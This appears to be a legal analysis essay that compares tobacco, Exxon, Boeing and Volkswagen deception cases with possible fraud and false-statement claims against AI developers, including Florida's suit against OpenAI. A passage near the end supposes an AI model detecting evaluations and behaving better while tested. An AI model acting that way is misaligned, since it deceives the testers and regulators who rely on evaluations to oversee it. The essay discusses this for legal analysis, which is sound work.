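*Sierra Club, Inc. v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*, a 2025 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is the best guide to the likely defences. Environmental groups had accused Exxon of making single-use plastics that it knew would become pollution while promoting them as recyclable. The judge let the nuisance claim proceed because Exxon had allegedly made and sold the plastics knowing they would become pollution. He said its public statements alone would not have been enough.

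The judge dismissed the claim under the Unfair Competition Law but allowed the groups to amend it. They had relied on wildlife statutes against permitting pollution to enter state waters, but Exxon no longer controlled the plastic by the time people littered. AI developers would have more trouble with that argument because they run many of their models on computers they control. The judge also refused to call Exxon's conduct unfair merely because it harmed the environment. AI companies will probably argue that a general fear of catastrophe is an equally vague basis for calling conduct unfair.

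They will also say that most of the harm hasn't happened. Exxon's plastic was already on the beaches, whereas the nonprofits mainly want to prevent a future disaster. OpenAI argued in Hunt's case that nuisance law doesn't cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). It also argued that the dispute was a political question, but the judge didn't decide that point. A state judge might well hesitate to shut down much of a national industry that Congress has chosen not to stop.

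The four nonprofits have avoided some of Hunt's difficulties. California's courts don't apply the federal rule on injury. A plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but in *Sierra Club* the judge accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to deal with the problem. The nonprofits say they have done so, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Suing five developers at once also weakens the objection that rivals would carry on, although developers in China still could.

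Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment on the day of the filing and that the other companies didn't immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant by November 13. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served, so the companies' first answers weren't due before mid-December.

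## Fraud by public denial: tobacco, Exxon and the state suits against OpenAI

A fraud case, unlike a nuisance case, depends on what people said and whether they believed it. An executive who publicly puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% has little to fear from fraud law, but one who tells customers that catastrophe is impossible and emails a friend the same day that the chance is 20% could be in serious trouble.

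Cigarette makers and Exxon are the best-known companies accused of denying in public what they knew in private. Governments have sued both, with very different results. Since June 2026, nine states have accused OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

The details vary by state, but someone who sues for common-law fraud generally has to prove five things:

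1. The defendant made a false statement about a material fact, or told a half-truth about one.
2. The defendant knew it was false, or didn't care whether it was true.
3. The defendant meant the plaintiff to rely on it.
4. The plaintiff did rely on it, and reasonably.
5. Relying on it cost the plaintiff something.

In fraud law, a person's belief counts as a fact. In *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English case about company directors who lied about why they were borrowing money, Lord Justice Bowen wrote that a man's state of mind "is as much a fact as the state of his digestion". American courts take much the same view. So an executive who says "I believe our technology is safe" misstates a fact if he doesn't believe it.

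Silence usually isn't fraud. California courts make exceptions for people who owe a special duty of loyalty, who actively hide a material fact, who alone know it, or who disclose only part of it. The last three exceptions normally apply only between people doing business with each other, such as a seller and a buyer. An AI executive's silence about catastrophic risk would not defraud a stranger who has never used the company's products.

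Reliance is an even bigger obstacle. If a disaster kills a man who never heard the executive's reassuring interview, his family can't claim he relied on it. A subscriber who heard it might recover the price of her subscription.

Consumer-protection statutes remove much of this burden, especially when a state brings the case. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, Florida's courts define a deceptive act as one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", and the definition includes omissions. The state can also collect up to $10,000 for each violation if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive. Federal racketeering law, which the government used against the cigarette makers, sets a stricter standard for knowledge but also doesn't require proof of reliance.

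| | Common-law fraud | Florida's consumer law, in a suit by the state | Mail or wire fraud, in a federal racketeering suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the defendant have done? | Made a false statement or told a half-truth | Said or omitted something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Taken part in a scheme to deceive people about something material |
| Must the defendant have known? | Yes, or not cared | Not for an injunction; "should have known" is enough for penalties | Yes |
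| Must anyone have relied on it? | Yes | No | No |

Consumer laws cover only trade or commerce. Florida's covers advertising, offering and providing goods or services. An advertisement for a chatbot plainly qualifies, but a chief executive's answer to a senator may not.

### The cigarette makers

On January 4, 1954, a few weeks after the Plaza Hotel meeting, the cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research. They also wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

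The industry's own files were much less reassuring. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research for the company and found that it tended to support a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1963, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

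The US Justice Department sued tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 law written mainly to fight organised crime. The government had to show that the companies worked together as an enterprise and committed a pattern of listed crimes, which include mail fraud and wire fraud. An advertisement or press release that furthered the deception could count as one of those crimes if it went out by post, telephone or broadcast, and the government didn't have to prove that any smoker had believed it.

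After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the tobacco companies in *United States v. Philip Morris* in August 2006. She found that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for over 50 years. They had denied that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, while adjusting the nicotine in cigarettes to keep people smoking. They had also misled people about "light" cigarettes, secondhand smoke and their marketing to teenagers, and had destroyed or hidden documents.

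A federal appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. It doubted the theory of "collective intent", under which a court could establish a company's guilty intent by combining what different employees knew. It didn't have to settle the question because the evidence showed that senior people knew the truth themselves. A plaintiff would face the same doubt if they tried to combine a worried AI researcher's memo with a cheerful speech by a chief executive who had never read the memo.

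The companies paid no damages in this case. The government had asked for $280 billion of past profits, but the appeals court held in 2005 that the racketeering law allows only remedies that prevent future violations. Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five subjects, from the health effects of smoking to the design of cigarettes. The companies appealed over the wording for years and got the courts to remove a preamble saying that they had deliberately deceived the public. One of the final statements read, "Smoking kills, on average, 1,200 Americans. Every day." The statements reached newspapers and television in November 2017, 63 years after the Frank Statement.

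Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette makers, had broken with the others in 1997 and admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. Kessler imposed no orders on it because she saw no reasonable likelihood that it would return to the fraud.

### Seven chief executives under oath

The most famous tobacco denial came on April 14, 1994, when the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to a House subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked each whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. Six answered by stating a belief. William Campbell of Philip Morris said, "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes." The seventh, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, said that cigarettes and nicotine "clearly do not meet the classic definition of addiction".

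The Justice Department investigated for about five years and charged none of the executives with perjury. Under the federal statute, a witness commits perjury by swearing to something material "which he does not believe to be true". Prosecutors would therefore have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what each man believed when he testified. Yeaman's memo makes the later denial look very bad, but a company lawyer's view in 1963 doesn't show what another executive believed 31 years later.

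The word "addictive" gave the tobacco executives another defense. The US surgeon general's 1964 report had called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, partly because smokers don't become intoxicated. The surgeon general changed that view in 1988, but an executive could say he still used the older definition, and using an outdated definition isn't perjury.

Jeffrey Wigand, formerly head of research at Brown & Williamson, said on television in 1996 that his old boss, Thomas Sandefur, had perjured himself at the hearing, but even this insider's account didn't settle the matter. Wigand said people at the company commonly said they were in the "nicotine delivery business". That is strong evidence that Sandefur knew why people smoked, but a defence lawyer would point out that executives can know customers buy a product for its drug, as coffee sellers do, without believing the drug is addictive.

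A witness can escape punishment for an answer he knows is misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction, because the answer was literally true and the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

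"Safe" and "catastrophic" are at least as open to interpretation as "addictive", so a congressional committee questioning an AI executive should define its terms. "What probability do you put on AI killing more than a million people by 2035?" is much harder to dodge than "Is it safe?". The executive can still say he doesn't know, and to prove that this was a lie, prosecutors would need evidence, such as an email, that he had an estimate.

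Kessler had an easier task than the perjury prosecutors. She could use decades of documents to treat the industry's denials of addiction as part of a long scheme, and she only needed to find that fraud was more likely than not.

### Exxon's projections

Exxon began studying climate change seriously in the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected every warming projection they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers from 1977 to 2003. They compared the projections with the temperatures that followed, first by the change in temperature over time and then by how much the planet warmed for a given increase in greenhouse gases and other influences. The second method doesn't penalise a scientist who understood the climate but guessed wrong about how much oil and coal people would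 burn.

Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method. On average, the scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as independent researchers did. Supran and colleagues gave the projections a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67–75%, while those James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38–66%.

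Meanwhile, the company's leaders disparaged this kind of work. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or sheer speculation. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent".

The study is good evidence that Exxon's scientists were competent, but weaker evidence of fraud, because it doesn't establish what Raymond or Tillerson privately believed, and an executive can sincerely distrust his own experts. Exxon's scientists also published much of the research in ordinary journals. ExxonMobil has said that people who accuse it of having known are wrong in their conclusions.

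This contrast would be harder to draw for an AI company. Exxon's projections were specific enough for outsiders to check against measured temperatures 40 years later. An executive's private estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe may never be checkable, so a plaintiff would have to show that the executive didn't believe his public statements, without being able to show that his private estimate was right.

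### Three lawsuits against Exxon

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018 over what it had told investors about carbon prices, a much narrower issue than climate science. The company had said that it planned for future climate rules by assuming a price on carbon emissions, which in rich countries would reach $80 a tonne by 2040. The state said Exxon's planners often used lower figures, which made some projects look more profitable than they were. Exxon replied that it used one figure to estimate how climate policies would affect worldwide demand for oil, and another to estimate what a particular project would pay for its own emissions.

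New York lost its case against Exxon in December 2019. It had sued under the Martin Act, a state securities law that doesn't require proof of intent or reliance. At the end of the trial, it dropped the two fraud claims that did require reliance. Justice Barry Ostrager still found that the state hadn't proved any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. No investor testified to having been misled. Ostrager stressed that the case was about securities fraud, not climate change, and that he was not absolving Exxon of responsibility for its emissions.

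New York lost partly because its best evidence didn't address its legal claim. Exxon's history of casting doubt on climate science made people angry, but the court had to decide whether investors would have cared about the difference between two accounting assumptions. A plaintiff who quotes an AI executive's fear of extinction in a case about some other statement may have the same problem.

Massachusetts made a broader claim in 2019 under its consumer-protection law. It accuses ExxonMobil of misleading consumers about its products' effect on the climate, and of failing to tell investors about the "systemic" risk climate change poses to the whole economy. The claim about investors is unusually close to a claim about AI catastrophe. The state's highest court let the case continue in 2022, holding that a state law protecting people who petition the government doesn't apply to enforcement suits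 by the attorney general. The case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, mainly for nuisance and trespass. They allege that the companies sold fossil fuels while misleading people about the danger, and want money to pay for the local costs of climate change. In May 2025, Colorado's supreme court voted five to two to let the suit proceed. The US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear the companies' appeal, and would normally decide it by summer 2027. The companies argue that federal law bars state courts from awarding damages for worldwide emissions. AI developers could make a similar argument about technology used worldwide.

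### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier filed a ten-count complaint against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman in state court on June 1, 2026.

| Count | Claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate testing, age checks or warnings |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices | Users, including children, had to accept one-sided terms they couldn't understand or negotiate |
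| 3 | Deceptive practices | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe, capable and well tested when it knew otherwise |
| 4 | Unfair practices, based on a federal children's privacy law | It collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
| 5 | Negligence | It failed to design, test and warn with reasonable care |
| 6 | Gross negligence | It consciously disregarded people's safety |
| 7 | Defective design | ChatGPT is more dangerous than ordinary users expect |
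| 8 | Failure to warn | Users never learned that it might suggest self-harm or violence |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI said ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | All of this endangered public health in Florida |

Florida names Altman as a defendant in every count except the ninth, which is for common-law fraud. In that count, the state alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" suits a consumer-protection claim better than common-law fraud, which requires knowledge or recklessness.

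Some of Florida's evidence of what Altman knew concerns risks to humanity as a whole. Besides his 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, the complaint quotes a blog post from the same year in which he wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. It also describes his worry about AI that designs new pathogens, and the guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he keeps in case of disaster. In the design count, the state alleges that he knew ChatGPT could cause harm up to and including human extinction, and released it anyway.

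The rest concerns how he ran the company. According to the complaint:

- Altman told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of its forthcoming GPT-4 model. The board asked for proof and learned that the panel hadn't approved some of them.
- In 2023 he said the company's lawyers had advised that another model didn't need a safety review. OpenAI's general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression".
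- In 2024 he overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, which got one week of evaluation instead of months.
- OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on keeping advanced AI under control, and gave it 1–2%.

These are allegations, and Florida took many of them from a New Yorker article of April 2026 rather than from OpenAI's files. If they are true, the second kind of evidence is far more useful to the state. Altman wrote about extinction on his blog, gave interviews about it and told a journalist about the gas masks, which shows that he knew of a danger but also that he told people about it. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's announcement of the case, Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of "concealing serious risks", and Altman's public statements are poor evidence of that.

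The alleged promise about computing power is the closest thing in the complaint to a lie about catastrophic risk. The promise was public, and someone could check it against the company's records. Yet Florida doesn't include it in the deception count's list of false statements, which mostly covers ChatGPT's safety, abilities and humanlike manner, and the company's claims about testing.

OpenAI responded to the June suit by saying it had built protections for minors into its products, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. It also tried to move the case to federal court. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported on September 14 that a federal judge had sent it back to state court.

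### The extinction motion

Two weeks later, on September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. The order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. It would also stop the company from giving ChatGPT human attributes, prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, or advertising it as "safe, accurate, or reliable".

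Florida now put catastrophic risk at the centre of its argument. It claimed that OpenAI itself concedes that its service poses "an existential risk to the continued survival of humankind" (Rohrer, 2026, *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*). The state relied on Jacob Coxon and on Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano had written of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and didn't think OpenAI was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Florida also called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), a Slashdot repost of an Ars Technica report.

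Florida also used OpenAI's calls for regulation against it. An OpenAI essay and an open letter from 1,300 people in the industry had supported enforced slowdowns if they became necessary. The state's lawyers concluded that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The argument is clever but not quite fair, because a company can want a rule that slows it and its rivals equally without wanting a judge in Highlands County to stop it alone.

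OpenAI gave roughly that answer. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that developing AI safely "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He added that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. He was speaking to reporters, not presenting a legal defence, and he didn't address whether OpenAI had conceded an existential risk. No ruling on the motion has been reported.

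A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the state is likely to win, money couldn't repair the harm, and the order would serve the public interest. Human extinction is irreparable, but the state would have to connect it to one of the ten counts. The warnings support the nuisance and gross negligence counts but offer little support for the deception count. If OpenAI has publicly conceded an existential risk, Florida can't easily argue that it deceived the public about that risk.

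Uthmeier could reply that most people see the advertisements and few read the essays. OpenAI's commercial about running a 2,000-acre farm, for example, doesn't mention extinction. That is a reasonable point about audiences, but a court would probably take "safe" in an advertisement to mean that the chatbot won't hurt the person using it, not as a promise about systems that nobody has built.

The incidents cited in the motion may help the deception claim more than the quotations do. Walker and Lotz report that Florida cited an Axios article saying OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by AI models, when the public knew of dozens. Most of those investigated so far had caused no known real-world harm. Still, a company that described its record as a few dozen incidents while counting thousands would be telling a half-truth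 about something it had measured, and the state wouldn't need to prove what anyone privately predicted.

### Eight more states

Eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

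These suits, as reported, are about harm to users rather than catastrophic risk, as was most of Florida's original complaint. The states could win all of them without a court deciding what an executive must say about extinction. A state can use chat logs, test results and deaths to show that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers. But to show that OpenAI lied about catastrophic risk, the state would need a reassuring statement about that risk and proof that the speaker didn't believe it.

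### Finding a contradiction

Tobacco and oil executives mostly reassured people, so almost any frank internal memo contradicted their public statements. Many AI leaders have spent years issuing warnings, so a memo in which one of them writes that AI might kill everyone is consistent with what they told Congress. A claimant against an AI executive therefore has to find two statements that can't both be sincere, preferably made by the same person about the same systems at about the same time.

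| Public statement | Private evidence against it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could go very badly" | An email putting the chance of catastrophe at 20% | The two are consistent |
| "We take safety seriously" | Staff complaints that safety comes last | The statement is too vague to be false |
| A promise of 20% of computing power for safety | Records showing 1–2% | The company meant it at the time and changed its plans |
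| "Our tests rule out a catastrophe from this model" | An email by the same person saying the tests can't detect the main danger | Very little, if the email is about the same model |

Most AI leaders make statements like the first pair, and fraud law doesn't require them to be more precise. The last pair is invented, but a plaintiff should look for statements like it, which an executive is most likely to make when a launch is close and customers are nervous.

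Coxon's allegation that executives soften their language for the press won't support a fraud case without a name, a date and a private remark to compare with the public one. Much of the evidence against the cigarette makers came from leaks and earlier lawsuits, especially Minnesota's, whose 1998 settlement opened millions of pages of company files. If Florida's case survives, the state will be able to demand OpenAI's emails.

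## Concealing safety knowledge from regulators: Boeing and Volkswagen

Contradictions are easier to find when a company has had to answer a regulator's questions before selling its product. Boeing needed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve the 737 MAX before American airlines could fly it, and Volkswagen needed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to approve its diesel cars. Both companies misled those agencies and later admitted to federal crimes.

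### The offences

Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully tells the federal government something false about a material fact can go to prison for up to five years. This applies even if the statement wasn't made under oath and nobody asked for it. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man whose wife had left him told the FBI that she had been kidnapped, and later told the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president, hoping the agencies would find her. The Supreme Court held that section 1001 covered both lies.

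The section also forbids concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require proof that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose it. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a government official. He had asked an ethics officer for advice about a golf trip to Scotland and left out facts about the lobbyist who invited him. The court held that asking for advice hadn't obliged him to tell the officer everything.

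Section 371 punishes conspiracy to defraud the United States. Two or more people commit this crime if they agree to obstruct an agency's lawful work by dishonest means and one of them takes a step towards doing so, even if the government loses no money. Half-truths can be part of such a scheme.

False certification means signing a statement that something meets a legal requirement when the signer knows it doesn't. Prosecutors can usually charge it under section 1001, and some other statutes, including the Clean Air Act, also make it a crime. A signature helps prosecutors a great deal because it shows who made the statement and when.

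### How MCAS dropped out of the manuals

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the plane's nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so repeatedly.

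According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2021 agreement with Boeing, the FAA made two separate decisions about the plane. One group decided whether it was airworthy. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, compared it with the previous 737 and decided how much extra training pilots needed, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Level B generally meant a computer-based course, while Level D meant time in a full flight simulator. Boeing badly wanted Level B, having promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed a simulator.

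Boeing first told the training group that MCAS would operate only in an unusual high-speed turn. Engineers then extended it to much lower speeds, including those just after take-off. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, wrote to a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator at low speed. He added that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

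A person who unknowingly passes on outdated information commits no crime, but Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots then failed to correct the record. In January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its draft training report, saying that it operated far outside normal flight. The final report that July required only Level B training and didn't mention MCAS. Airlines relied on that report, so their manuals and courses also left out the software, and most pilots didn't know it existed.

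Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS on both planes. The federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) attributes the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to the software. That is a little too simple, since a design that depended on one sensor was dangerous however well Boeing described it, and the Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin. After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX until Boeing had weakened MCAS and connected it to two sensors, according to Fortune (2024).

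Other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change. The crime was deceiving the FAA group that decided on training. An AI company could similarly describe a model fully to one government office and mislead another, and the full disclosure wouldn't necessarily excuse the misleading one.

### A confession without a conviction

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed the same day to drop the charge after three years if the company complied with the terms of their agreement. Michigan Public's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes* (2021) reported that Boeing admitted misleading regulators but didn't plead guilty. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* gives a penalty of $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total, alongside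 $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families.

Forkner was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and his lawyers argued that engineers had withheld information from him and that his messages described a malfunctioning simulator. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all four remaining counts in less than two hours.

That October the trial judge in Boeing's case, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the company's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" the passengers, according to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Relatives of people killed by AI would struggle to show that a public warning would have saved anyone. Causation was easier to assess in Boeing's case because the company had deceived a single group of officials about a single decision.

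In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and in May prosecutors said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor.

In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to a more lenient deal, under which they would dismiss the charge. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing again admitted breaking section 371. It agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, or about $1.28 million for each person killed, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety. It would hire its own compliance consultant instead of answering to a monitor.

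In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor called the prosecutors' fear of losing at trial "unserious", since they had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive. He dismissed the case anyway, because a judge can't refuse a dismissal merely for thinking that prosecutors have chosen badly. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026. It refused in May to rehear it, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. By September the families' payments were about to begin, according to Ryan (2026) in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*.

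### "As safe as any airplane"

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both crashes, got into trouble for what he told the public. A month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a press release that he had edited and approved. It picked out the parts of an Indonesian report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance, and called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". It left out that an internal review had already found that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue", and that Boeing was redesigning the system.

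After the second crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through certification, although he had seen information that called this into question. The SEC (2022) found that he and Boeing had negligently misled investors. He paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Muilenburg had left the company with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. (Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors over how they had overseen safety.)

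The press release is the part of the Boeing case that most resembles an AI executive's reassurances. In it, Muilenburg expressed general confidence in a product while a specific internal finding suggested otherwise. The SEC compared his words with a document, so it didn't have to show how likely he privately thought another crash was.

### Volkswagen's test mode

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA. Its application must list and justify every device that changes how the emissions controls work, but Volkswagen left one out.

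The EPA measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car's wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers. Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and the length of the drive to detect when a test was under way. It ran the emissions controls fully during tests and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

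Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions almost by accident. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to test three diesel cars on California roads. They had hoped to show that American rules kept diesels clean. The BMW mostly stayed within the emissions limit, but the Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and the Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times.

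California's regulators and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the excess emissions. For more than a year, the company blamed technical faults and odd driving conditions. It also recalled cars for a software update that it called a repair but that made them better at detecting a test. The regulators tested the cars again, found that their emissions were still too high, and threatened not to approve the next year's models. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015.

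In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The obstruction charge arose because employees had destroyed documents. The company paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle the government's civil claims, in addition to far larger sums for customers. An American judge sentenced two employees to prison: James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years.

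Germany's prosecutions have gone on much longer. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*, in the German newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung, reported that their appeals are still open. The last of five large trials began on November 24, 2026. Prosecutors accuse the six defendants of, among other things, knowing about the software and failing to stop production and sales, according to the same newspaper's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, thirteen years after Volkswagen's confession.

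Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive at the time, may never face a verdict. The United States charged him in 2018, but Germany doesn't normally extradite its citizens to countries outside the European Union. German prosecutors accused him of fraud and of failing to tell investors about the software in time. Business Day (2024) also lists a charge of giving false testimony to a parliamentary committee. He has denied criminal responsibility. His trial stopped because of his health, and the court "provisionally terminated" it in July 2025, according to The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025).

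### Who paid

| Company or person | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Boeing | $487.2 million in criminal penalties, $200 million to the SEC, no conviction |
| Forkner, chief technical pilot | Acquitted |
| Muilenburg, chief executive | $1 million civil penalty, no criminal charge |
| Volkswagen | Guilty plea, $4.3 billion to the US government |
| Liang and Schmidt, engineer and office head | 40 months and seven years in prison |
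| Four former Volkswagen managers | Two prison terms and two suspended sentences, under appeal |
| Rupert Stadler, chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi | Fine and suspended sentence |
| Winterkorn, chief executive | Agreed to pay Volkswagen €11 million, trial provisionally ended |

Stadler was the most senior person convicted as of May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and he avoided prison by admitting what the magazine called fraud by negligence. Winterkorn paid €11 million under a settlement with his former employer rather than a court order (Fortune, 2024).

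Forkner's main defence was that Boeing had made him a scapegoat for its culture, and the four convicted Volkswagen managers say much the same about themselves. They have a point, but part of the reason prosecutions reach people at their level is that engineers and compliance staff fill in the forms and answer the regulator's emails. The false statements are therefore usually theirs, and it is hard to convict a chief executive of lying to a regulator without evidence that he or she communicated with it.

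### What the government asks AI developers

No federal agency has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release, so frontier developers have no equivalent of the EPA's application form to complete. Some states now require developers to report certain risks and incidents, under statutes that carry their own penalties.

The closest federal equivalent for AI is voluntary testing. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let an office of the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine their models, though no law required them to. But section 1001 covers voluntary statements, so a developer that takes part has to tell the truth. If it gave the testers a less dangerous model than the one it planned to sell, and told them the two were the same, its conduct would be fairly close to Volkswagen's.

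A harder case arises when an AI model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, which can happen without any engineer having planned it. A developer that doesn't know its model does this isn't lying when it hands over good results. If it knows and assures the government that the results reflect ordinary use, it has made a false statement of fact. If it knows but hands over the results without comment, prosecutors would need to show either a duty to disclose or a dishonest scheme. The testing agreement might create that duty, depending on its wording.

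Voluntary testing also gives companies a reason not to take part, because letting officials in exposes them to a risk of prosecution that they could avoid by refusing all contact.

### Testimony to Congress

Members of Congress can ask witnesses about anything, including their beliefs. A witness who lies under oath risks a perjury charge. Section 1001 also covers lies told without an oath, but mainly in a committee's "investigation or review". An ordinary hearing about a proposed law may not qualify, so a committee that wants reliable answers should put its witnesses under oath.

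Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then pointed out that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal asked again, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

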